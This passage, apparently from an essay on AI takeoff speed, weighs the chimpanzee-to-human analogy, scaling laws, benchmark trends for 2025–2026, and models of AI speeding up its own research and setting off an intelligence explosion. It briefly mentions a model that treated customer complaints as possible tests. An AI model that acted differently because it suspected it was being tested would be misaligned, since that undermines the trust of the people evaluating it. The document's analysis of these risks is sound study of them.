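The early record fits the brain-based explanation better. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that *Homo erectus* had the social skills needed for human culture, because its brain grew in childhood much as a chimpanzee's does and its tools varied little between groups. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) argues that individuals could have worked out for themselves how to make early stone tools. If both are right, about half of the growth in human brain size came before cumulative culture, and larger brains must have had some other benefit that outweighed the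 extra energy they needed.

### What AI gets from culture at the start

Magnus Vinding uses the cultural account to argue against a sudden leap in AI. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he says humans went "from zero to one" in two ways, by acquiring symbolic language and by beginning to improve on their ancestors' technology. A species can go from having no physics to having some only once, and everything after that is refinement. He adds that most of the leap took place between early and modern humans, through culture, so a better design for a single machine shouldn't be expected to repeat it.

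In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes the speed of the human leap to culture. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden burst of ability in AI. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on little except their genes. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which natural selection takes one step. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

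This calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. But even if the result is a thousand times too high, culture is still 100 times faster. Ability could therefore have risen sharply once people began passing on what they learned, without any sudden improvement in individual brains.

Pope argues that AI has no similar reserve of wasted learning. Developers use most of their computing to train large models directly, not to train billions of short-lived learners whose knowledge is then lost. They usually start each new model from scratch, but the earlier training runs are comparatively small. If each year's largest run uses 4.5 times as much computing as the last, all the earlier ones together use only about 29% as much as the newest. Reusing all that work would help, but far less than culture helped humans.

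Cannell describes the change in terms of training data. He estimates that a human brain gets about ten times as much effective training as a chimpanzee's, because it is three times larger, learns for about twice as long and has a slightly better design. But people also learn from a compressed record of what earlier people learned, whereas a chimpanzee learns only from its own life. The amount of experience behind each human mind therefore grew with the population, instead of staying fixed at one lifetime.

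Language models have been trained on this record from the beginning. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 95,000 years to read without a break. Gaining access to accumulated knowledge was likely one cause of the human leap, but AI companies can't repeat that step because their models already have this access.

If culture accounts for most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, that difference doesn't show what a brain three times larger would have achieved alone. This makes it weaker evidence that an AI model three times larger would make a similar leap. But GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person has read, and later models trained on the same kind of text can do much more. The quality of the learner therefore matters as well as the culture it learns from, and that quality could still improve suddenly for other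 reasons.

### Brains and culture together

Culture may have begun with a slightly better brain. Yudkowsky considered this possibility in 2013, in an exchange with an imagined opponent. He suggested that chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. On this view, human power requires both a capable brain and a way to pass on knowledge, so neither fully explains it.

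Part of the chimpanzee argument still holds, because a small change to the brain could have had enormous effects by making culture possible, even if it made each individual only slightly cleverer. But in that case the effects took many thousands of years to build up, because people first had to discover the knowledge that culture passes on.

Culture may also have improved brains. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own. This fits the idea that animals with more chances to learn from one another evolve brains that are better at learning in general, although comparing two species can't establish it.

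People who share a culture still differ widely in what they can do. Vinding's own example is chess, where a beginner may be rated 300 and the best player has reached 2,882. Computers needed about four decades and a million times more computing power to go from beating novices to beating the world champion. Training and practice explain some of the human range, but access to chess books seems unlikely to explain all of it.

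Vinding instead concludes from these figures that the gap between the best human chess player and a perfect one is smaller than the range among human players. By one estimate, a perfect player would have a rating of about 3,600, roughly 700 points above the best human. But nobody knows whether science or engineering has a limit as close to the best human performance as chess does.

### Could AI have a cultural leap of its own?

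Yudkowsky's imagined opponent argues that learning to pass on knowledge was a one-time gain. If humans have already crossed that threshold, larger brains or better algorithms won't bring the same gain again. Yudkowsky replies that we may be only 1% of the way past it. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and transfer complete skills directly.

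The opponent answers that going from no transmission to a little may matter more than going from a little to perfect transmission. Yudkowsky asks why, if the first step mattered most, printing seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech. The comparison is suggestive, but printing arrived when there were many more people and much more knowledge to spread. Yudkowsky concludes that our ancestors probably did cross real thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical" that all the big ones are in the past.

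In Henrich's model, α is zero for an exact copy of an AI's weights because no skill is lost, so even a small population can keep every improvement as long as someone keeps the file. But the rate of improvement still depends on the logarithm of N, so a million learners improve only about twice as fast as a thousand. Identical copies may also try similar things, which would make β small. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2026) warns that people who know an existing solution tend to explore less and can miss a better one. AI systems trained on the same human record might have this problem too.

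Pope's argument also leaves room for AI to gain from copies of a model sharing what they learn. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so what one copy works out during a task is lost afterwards unless someone saves it in notes or uses it in later training. The model is like Pope's animals in this way, since their learning is lost when they die. If a million copies could reliably share what they learned, each could draw on a million times its own experience. Much of that experience would be repetitive, and the benefit would be smaller if notes and retraining already captured the most useful parts.

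Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AIs began doing most AI research, or if they gathered their own new data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many times faster than anything before it. He also thinks either would be easier to manage, because developers can already experiment on early examples of both.

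## What AI gains when models are scaled up

AI developers can triple the size of a neural network and see what it learns, which nobody can do with an ape's brain. They use the results of such experiments to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the compute used in training.

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on up to 500 billion tokens. The loss at the end of training was close to

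L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights (also called parameters), and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters on the right are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Doubling N or D cuts the matching term by roughly a fifth.

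In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most extra computing power to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

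The formula is now partly out of date. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because small models are cheaper to run. The formula also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers now add a great deal of ability afterwards. Even in pretraining, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen unusually fast since early 2026.

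### Tripling Chinchilla

Davidson's AI equivalent of the step from chimpanzee to human was a model three times larger, trained on three times as much data. For Chinchilla, that means going from 70 to 210 billion weights and from 1.4 to 4.2 trillion tokens. Training compute is about 6ND, so it rises ninefold, from 5.9 × 10²³ to 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the predicted losses are

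before: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

after: 1.69 + 0.057 + 0.120 ≈ 1.87.

Nine times the compute reduces the loss by less than 4%.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a graph and fitted the formula again. They noticed that the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors then confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made matters worse by inflating the data term by about 13%. The corrected formula is

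L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

and it predicts a fall from 1.97 to 1.92.

The correction also resolved a contradiction. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, which the team's two other methods supported. The new constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the rule of equal growth from α and β being nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to weights almost constant as compute grows.

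Tripling Chinchilla lowers its loss from 1.97 to 1.92, a fall of less than 3%. But no model can get below 1.82 on this formula, so the fall is about a third of the roughly 0.16 by which Chinchilla could still improve. The formula predicts gradual improvement with no threshold, but it was fitted to models with up to 16 billion weights, so it can't rule out a threshold in much larger ones.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

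Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in 100 is the answer to a problem, and a model that can't solve such problems assigns the right answer a probability of 1%. A better model solves them and assigns the right answer 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(90) ≈ 4.5, so the average loss falls by 0.045. That is most of the improvement predicted for the tripled Chinchilla, and in this example it corresponds to going from almost never solving these problems to nearly always solving them.

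The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU and 10.7 higher on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Some of the gain may have come from other changes, such as a better training algorithm. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on a few subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee progress on any particular skill.

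### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if small language models lacked them and large ones had them. On MMLU, for example, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have expected the large ones to fail too. This looked like the chimpanzee argument, in which more of the same hardware suddenly produces something new.

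Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring produced most of these jumps. For example, if a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, improving from 90% to 98% accuracy per digit raises the success rate from 35% to 82%. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its sudden improvement became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-bench showed up under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

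They were probably right about what was happening inside most of these models. But a jump can still matter in practice, because a bank can't use a payment system that gets only nine digits out of ten right. Partial credit is useful mainly because it can warn us that a model is close to becoming useful or dangerous.

Later work found that scoring doesn't explain everything. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tests, including MMLU, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below about 2.2 and then improved, even under measures that gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues briefly trained weak models on examples of a task they couldn't yet do. This revealed progress that ordinary testing had missed, and let the researchers predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four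 times as much compute. That warning is useful but short, because developers have recently been increasing training compute about fourfold each year.

Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed a theory of how a model could gain skills suddenly while its loss falls smoothly. In their theory, a network learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often, and may learn each one abruptly. The total loss still falls smoothly because it adds up thousands of these small steps. If they are right, a smooth scaling law is poor evidence against a sudden gain in one skill. But a jump like the one in the chimpanzee argument would need a single skill that a great many others depend on.

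### The record of 2025 and 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

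Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same difference in four measures. On three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training. Progress may have been slower in other areas.

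The one-off jump was modest. In September 2024 the trend line for reasoning models was less than 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. That is far below the more than ten years of progress that AI Impacts counted as a rare advance. The steeper slope mattered more, and by November 2026 it had added about 17 points to what the slower trend would have given, more than three times as much as the jump.

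Progress may have sped up again in late 2026. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 173.4, compared with a trend value of about 168 for the week of its release in November. This put it almost five months ahead of the trend. Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked second with 169.8, was also above the trend. But Fable 5.2 was still just inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that week, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1.

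Scores on single tests rose much more abruptly. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar games and must work out the rules itself. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and 97.7% on one adapted to it.

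Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) gives the best scores on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many online freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs, an AI system can complete from start to finish.

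| Measure | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI | 158.6 (March 2026) | 173.4 (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | under 10% (Opus 4.5) | 88% (Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 16.1% (July 2026) |

### How the choice of measure shapes the curve

A steady rise in general ability can produce a sudden rise on a single test. Epoch AI's mathematics index assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

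1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat while the question is far too hard, climbs steeply when ability and difficulty are similar, and flattens again once the question is easy.

The FrontierMath scores roughly fit such a curve. Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 150.0 and Fable 5 has 162.5. A curve that passes through 10% at 150.0 and 88% at 162.5 gives 67% at 158.7, the ECI of GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. Some agreement is to be expected, because FrontierMath is one of the tests used to calculate the ECI. Still, the rise from under 10% to 88% took only 12.5 ECI points of general progress, or about 11 months at the trend rate.

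Much of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 may have a similar explanation. Designers want a new test to be hard for current models, so scores usually start near the bottom of the curve. While the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to 79%, the best ECI rose by about 15 points, or roughly 13 months of progress in eight months, which is fast but far less dramatic. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Adapting that software for GPT-6.2 Astra added almost 30 percentage points without any change to the model.

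Smooth indexes, like tests with sudden jumps, reflect a choice about how to measure progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of this figure before fitting a trend, so a straight line on its graph means that task length keeps doubling at a steady rate. Measured in hours of work, the same trend gets steeper every year. Equal gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needn't be equally useful either. Fable 5 scored only 4 points higher than GPT-5.5, but it completed 16.1% of the Remote Labor Index projects, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

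Epoch AI ran into the same problem when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the marking criteria on average, but that no model reached the standard the organisation expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two newer models didn't reach it either. If a later model does, the average score will rise modestly, while the pass rate will jump from zero. Which measure better predicts AI's economic effects depends on how cheaply people can finish the work that the models leave undone.

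The better evidence for smooth progress is that models of intermediate ability exist and get intermediate scores, as GPT-5.5 did on FrontierMath. A convincing example of the jump Yudkowsky has in mind would be a model that pulled far ahead on most measures at once, including those that give partial credit, with no intermediate models before it. The closest example in this record is the arrival of reasoning models, which amounted to nine months of progress.

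### The hominid slope

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also drew on human evolution at a conference in December 2024, but not to argue for a jump. He predicted that pretraining would end, because computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". In the Chinchilla formula, if the amount of training data (D) stops growing, the data term stays the same however large the number of parameters (N) becomes.

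Sutskever then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass. On logarithmic scales, most mammals lie near one straight line, but hominids follow a steeper one. In the talk, which xiyuanyang-code's *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* partly transcribes, he said that biology had found "some kind of different scaling". He offered this as a precedent, suggesting that AI researchers might also find a second way to scale.

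The slope of such a line is the exponent b in the formula

brain mass = k × (body mass)^b.

For mammals in general, b is about 0.75, so an animal with twice the body mass has a brain about 1.7 times as large. If *Australopithecus afarensis* weighed 40 kilograms and people today weigh 60, then b for hominids is roughly 2.7, since their brains average 446 and 1,330 ml. With that value, doubling body mass would make the brain more than six times as large.

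The graph compares brains with bodies, though, and doesn't show how much ability a larger brain provides. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts suggest that the human brain follows the same scaling rule as other primate brains, so the main change was that a body of a given size supported a larger brain. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company spending more of its income on chips, which doesn't require a new way of learning.

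Sutskever's forecast has held up better than the biology behind it. He named using more computation to answer each question as one possible successor to pretraining, three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best ECI score has since risen more than twice as fast as it did among non-reasoning models, so AI did get a different slope, with only a small step where the two trend lines meet.

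### Ability per tenfold compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the record of language models is a guide to future AI progress. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that a simpler, more brain-like learning method will eventually replace them. Once such a system does anything impressive that language models can't, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take perhaps only 0 to 30 more person-years of research.

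One reply tried to estimate how much ability extra compute adds, using the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. This improvement took less than three times as much compute and amounted to about 1.9 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people differ. At that rate, ten times the compute would add about four standard deviations.

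Comparing moments within a single run can exaggerate the speed of improvement, because the final version of the program was larger and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels of skill. The reply's estimate for Go is therefore two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Its guess for general AI is only about 1.2 at the point where the AI matches top human experts.

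These figures give very different waiting times. Suppose an AI starts as a skilled human, two standard deviations above the median, and has to reach 7.5, well beyond the best human. The reply put the increase in compute at 30 to 300 times at the rates seen in Go. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, it would be

10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times.

If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and nothing else improved, the wait would be two to four years in the first case and seven years in the second. Better algorithms would shorten both waits.

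The estimate of 1.2 is also much lower than the chimpanzee–human comparison might suggest. Davidson's extrapolation from brain size gave about 60 IQ points for a tripled brain, which is four standard deviations for roughly the same tenfold increase in compute. Neither number is reliable, because Davidson's extends a weak correlation far beyond any brain that exists and the estimate of 1.2 is an informed guess. A standard deviation among Go players also isn't the same as one in IQ.

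Byrnes could answer that these rates describe today's methods or a board game. In his analogy, language models correspond to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the brain-like method to AlphaGo. The reply was that, if this is right, language models should be able to do a large share of human work before the new method arrives, so the takeoff would not be a sudden one from nothing.

Another commenter argued that the gains should come one at a time, because natural selection keeps only changes that are useful when they appear. A third commenter objected that although engineers developed the steam engine gradually, someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This objection is good if researchers copy the brain, but weaker if they add each new idea to a system that already works, as AI companies generally do.

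### An uneven profile

The chimpanzee argument is about how fast AI will move along a line that runs from chimpanzees through ordinary people to geniuses. Current AI is hard to place on that line. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved question in his field and write a paper on it. The model found suitable public data and a clever research design, and Mollick judged the result better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

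Mollick also asked the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research was accurate, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model didn't detect any of the problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick had pointed it out.

Mowshowitz's review of the same model reports sharper contrasts between its strengths and weaknesses. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and a team of 1,000 AI agents turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. But its results were disappointing when it ran a simulated vending-machine business, where it paid 40% more for its stock, had trouble with memory and treated customer complaints as possible tests. Its gains over Claude Opus 5.5 were large on some benchmarks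 and close to nothing on others, whereas the few genetic changes that separate humans from other apes seem to have made humans capable in many subjects at once.

The gains are uneven even among technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's index but 164 on software engineering. At the trend rate, that is a difference of about five months. The gap between proving theorems and running a small shop is much wider, and the index doesn't measure it well because it relies on tasks that are easy to grade.

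AI models learn from text and from problems with checkable answers, so they can surpass the best people in one subject while an ordinary person still beats them at another. No animal between ape and human could have had such uneven abilities, because an early hominid had to find food, remember where it was and judge whom to trust before any talent for mathematics was useful.

AI will overtake people in different kinds of work at different times, which should spread out the effects of progress. But many jobs need the same few abilities that models still lack, such as a reliable memory over weeks of work or the judgement to see that a paper is too long. If one of those abilities improved quickly, AI could become able to do a wide range of jobs within a short time, even if the missing skills were only a small part of each job.

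## Does faster thinking make AI research go faster?

The speed argument matters most if the fast thinkers do AI research, because the better AI they build could then do the next round of research even faster. How much this speeds up progress depends on how much of AI research is thinking.

Suppose a researcher suspects that language models would learn more if they read easy texts before hard ones. She writes the code, trains small models with the texts in each order and compares their scores. If the idea looks good, she repeats the test with larger models. If it still works, her company may use it in a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. Faster thinking directly speeds up only the ideas and the code, but the project also needs experiments, chips and data.

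Experiments take as long as the chips need to run them. Hardware with higher serial speed could shorten a training run, which is a long sequence of steps, but each step processes millions of tokens and needs far more arithmetic than writing a single token. AI can help to design chips, but a chip factory takes years to build. AI systems can also help with data by filtering text and writing new problems with answers that a computer can check, but measurements of the physical world still have to come from instruments.

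### The part that stays slow

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the slow parts of a job limit what anyone can gain by speeding up the rest. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster and everything else takes as long as before,

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose thinking and writing code take up 90% of the time in AI research, and AI does both a million times faster. The total speed-up is

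1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0000009) ≈ 10.

If a tenth of the work stays at its current speed, thinking ten times faster would speed up research overall by a factor of 5.3, and thinking a hundred times faster would speed it up by a factor of 9.2. It would make almost no difference whether machines could think 10,000 or ten million times faster than people.

The slow part can shrink, though. Suppose the slow tenth is the time a researcher spends waiting for ten experiments, most of which fail. If thinking more beforehand let her find the answer with two, the waiting would take 2% of the original total time, and the limit on the overall speedup would rise from tenfold to fiftyfold. She could also test ideas on smaller models, stop bad runs early or replace some experiments with simulations. But small tests can mislead, and even careful ones led to the 2020 advice on model size that DeepMind later corrected.

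Yudkowsky accepts that thinking isn't the only bottleneck, and gives the example of a vaccine that takes a day to design and months to deploy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes one such delay during the COVID pandemic. The US regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice, which faster thinking wouldn't shorten.

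Delays like these help explain why Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its trend until very late. They don't change his view of takeoff, because an AI that rewrites its own software needs no clinical trial or regulator's permission. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, much less. AI research resembles both groups, since all the work is done on computers but the largest experiments are very expensive.

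### When progress feeds on itself

Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. The economist Charles Jones built this effect into a model of economic growth, and forecasters have applied a version of it to AI. Leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β.

Software efficiency, A, is how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is larger the faster ideas get harder to find. When research effort doubles, progress speeds up, and A can rise by a factor of 2^r, where r = λ/β, before growth falls back to its old rate.

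Once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so doubling A also doubles R. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. With λ at 1 and r at 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take less than five years. As with Solomonoff's equations, the infinity means that the model has stopped being valid. If r is 0.7 instead, AI still helps to improve itself, but each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last.

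OpenAI's growth in the years after it released ChatGPT gives one rough estimate of r. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and

r ≈ ln(3.0) ÷ ln(3.2) ≈ 0.95.

That is just below the threshold of 1. Using the number of published papers to measure effort instead gives central estimates above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The margins of error are wide, and the evidence as a whole doesn't settle whether the true figure is above or below 1.

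The data on both research effort and its results are poor. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that came to language models from computer vision, and counting one company's staff and chips leaves out the academic research the company uses. As for results, nobody has a good yearly record of software efficiency, so the estimates assume that it grew at a constant rate.

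Jones's model may not suit this question. He designed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an AI company might quickly multiply its effort a thousandfold. The formula sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. It also treats improving an AI as equivalent to running more copies of it, even though a billion copies of GPT-2 would not have invented much.

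Experiments could provide better evidence. A company could randomly assign its researchers different amounts of computing power and see how much each group discovers, or test how often improvements found on small models also work on large ones. The most realistic tests would need as much computing power as a leading training run, which only a few companies could afford.

In a smaller experiment, described in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Fast thinkers might still improve data by filtering it better, but they can't make people write more web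 pages. The largest models in the experiment used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than the biggest training runs of 2025, so the relative contributions of data and methods may be different at that scale.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

If AI supplies far more thinking while the number of chips stays the same, the result depends on how well thought can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the usual formula, with equal weight on compute (K) and labour (L), research effort is

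R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The table shows what happens to effort when labour grows a millionfold and compute doesn't grow at all.

| Elasticity (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | about 250,000 times |

When σ is 0.5, the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. Amdahl's law is therefore a pessimistic assumption about substitution, and much of the dispute over takeoff is about whether that assumption is right.

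Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of the analysis. When they used total research compute, labour seemed able to replace compute fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing size of leading models, which means realistic experiments need more compute, they found that labour and compute had to increase together. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle the matter, and the answer depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small models.

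Even an elasticity of 1, the middle row of the table, makes an explosion harder. In the estimate from OpenAI's growth, labour counts for only a third of research effort. If AI did all of the labour but the company's compute stopped growing, r would fall from 0.95 to about 0.3.

In these formulas, a thousand researchers at human speed equal one researcher who thinks a thousand times faster, but in practice the two would have different problems. The thousand would sometimes repeat one another's work, and if they had to share the same chips as before, each could run only a thousandth as many experiments. The fast researcher would avoid the duplication and could follow a long chain of reasoning in an afternoon, but would experience a one-day training run as almost three years of waiting. Running either kind of AI researcher would also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

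### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The losses measure how well each model predicts a sample of the company's own code that was kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so on average it was as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 equally likely ones. GPT-4 reached 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76, or 2.1 equally likely tokens, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

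In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further increase in compute reduces the loss by less.

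OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although it looks like AI speeding up its own development. OpenAI also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The old rate was also unusually low. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI improved its models mainly by teaching them to reason. Part of the sevenfold acceleration therefore comes from the company's return to pretraining.

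Some of the change might come from the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. In 2024 the company changed how its models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens hold more text, each is harder to predict. Without a correction, this would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. But Microsoft's MAI-2 model scored 0.819 on the same code, close to the score of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so low scores aren't limited to OpenAI's models.

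A model with a lower loss is not always more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, but objected that loss does not measure any of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he gave OpenAI's models as examples. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

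The reverse happened in 2026, when the loss broke sharply from its trend but the capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model could then be much better at prediction but only somewhat better at tasks that need long reasoning.

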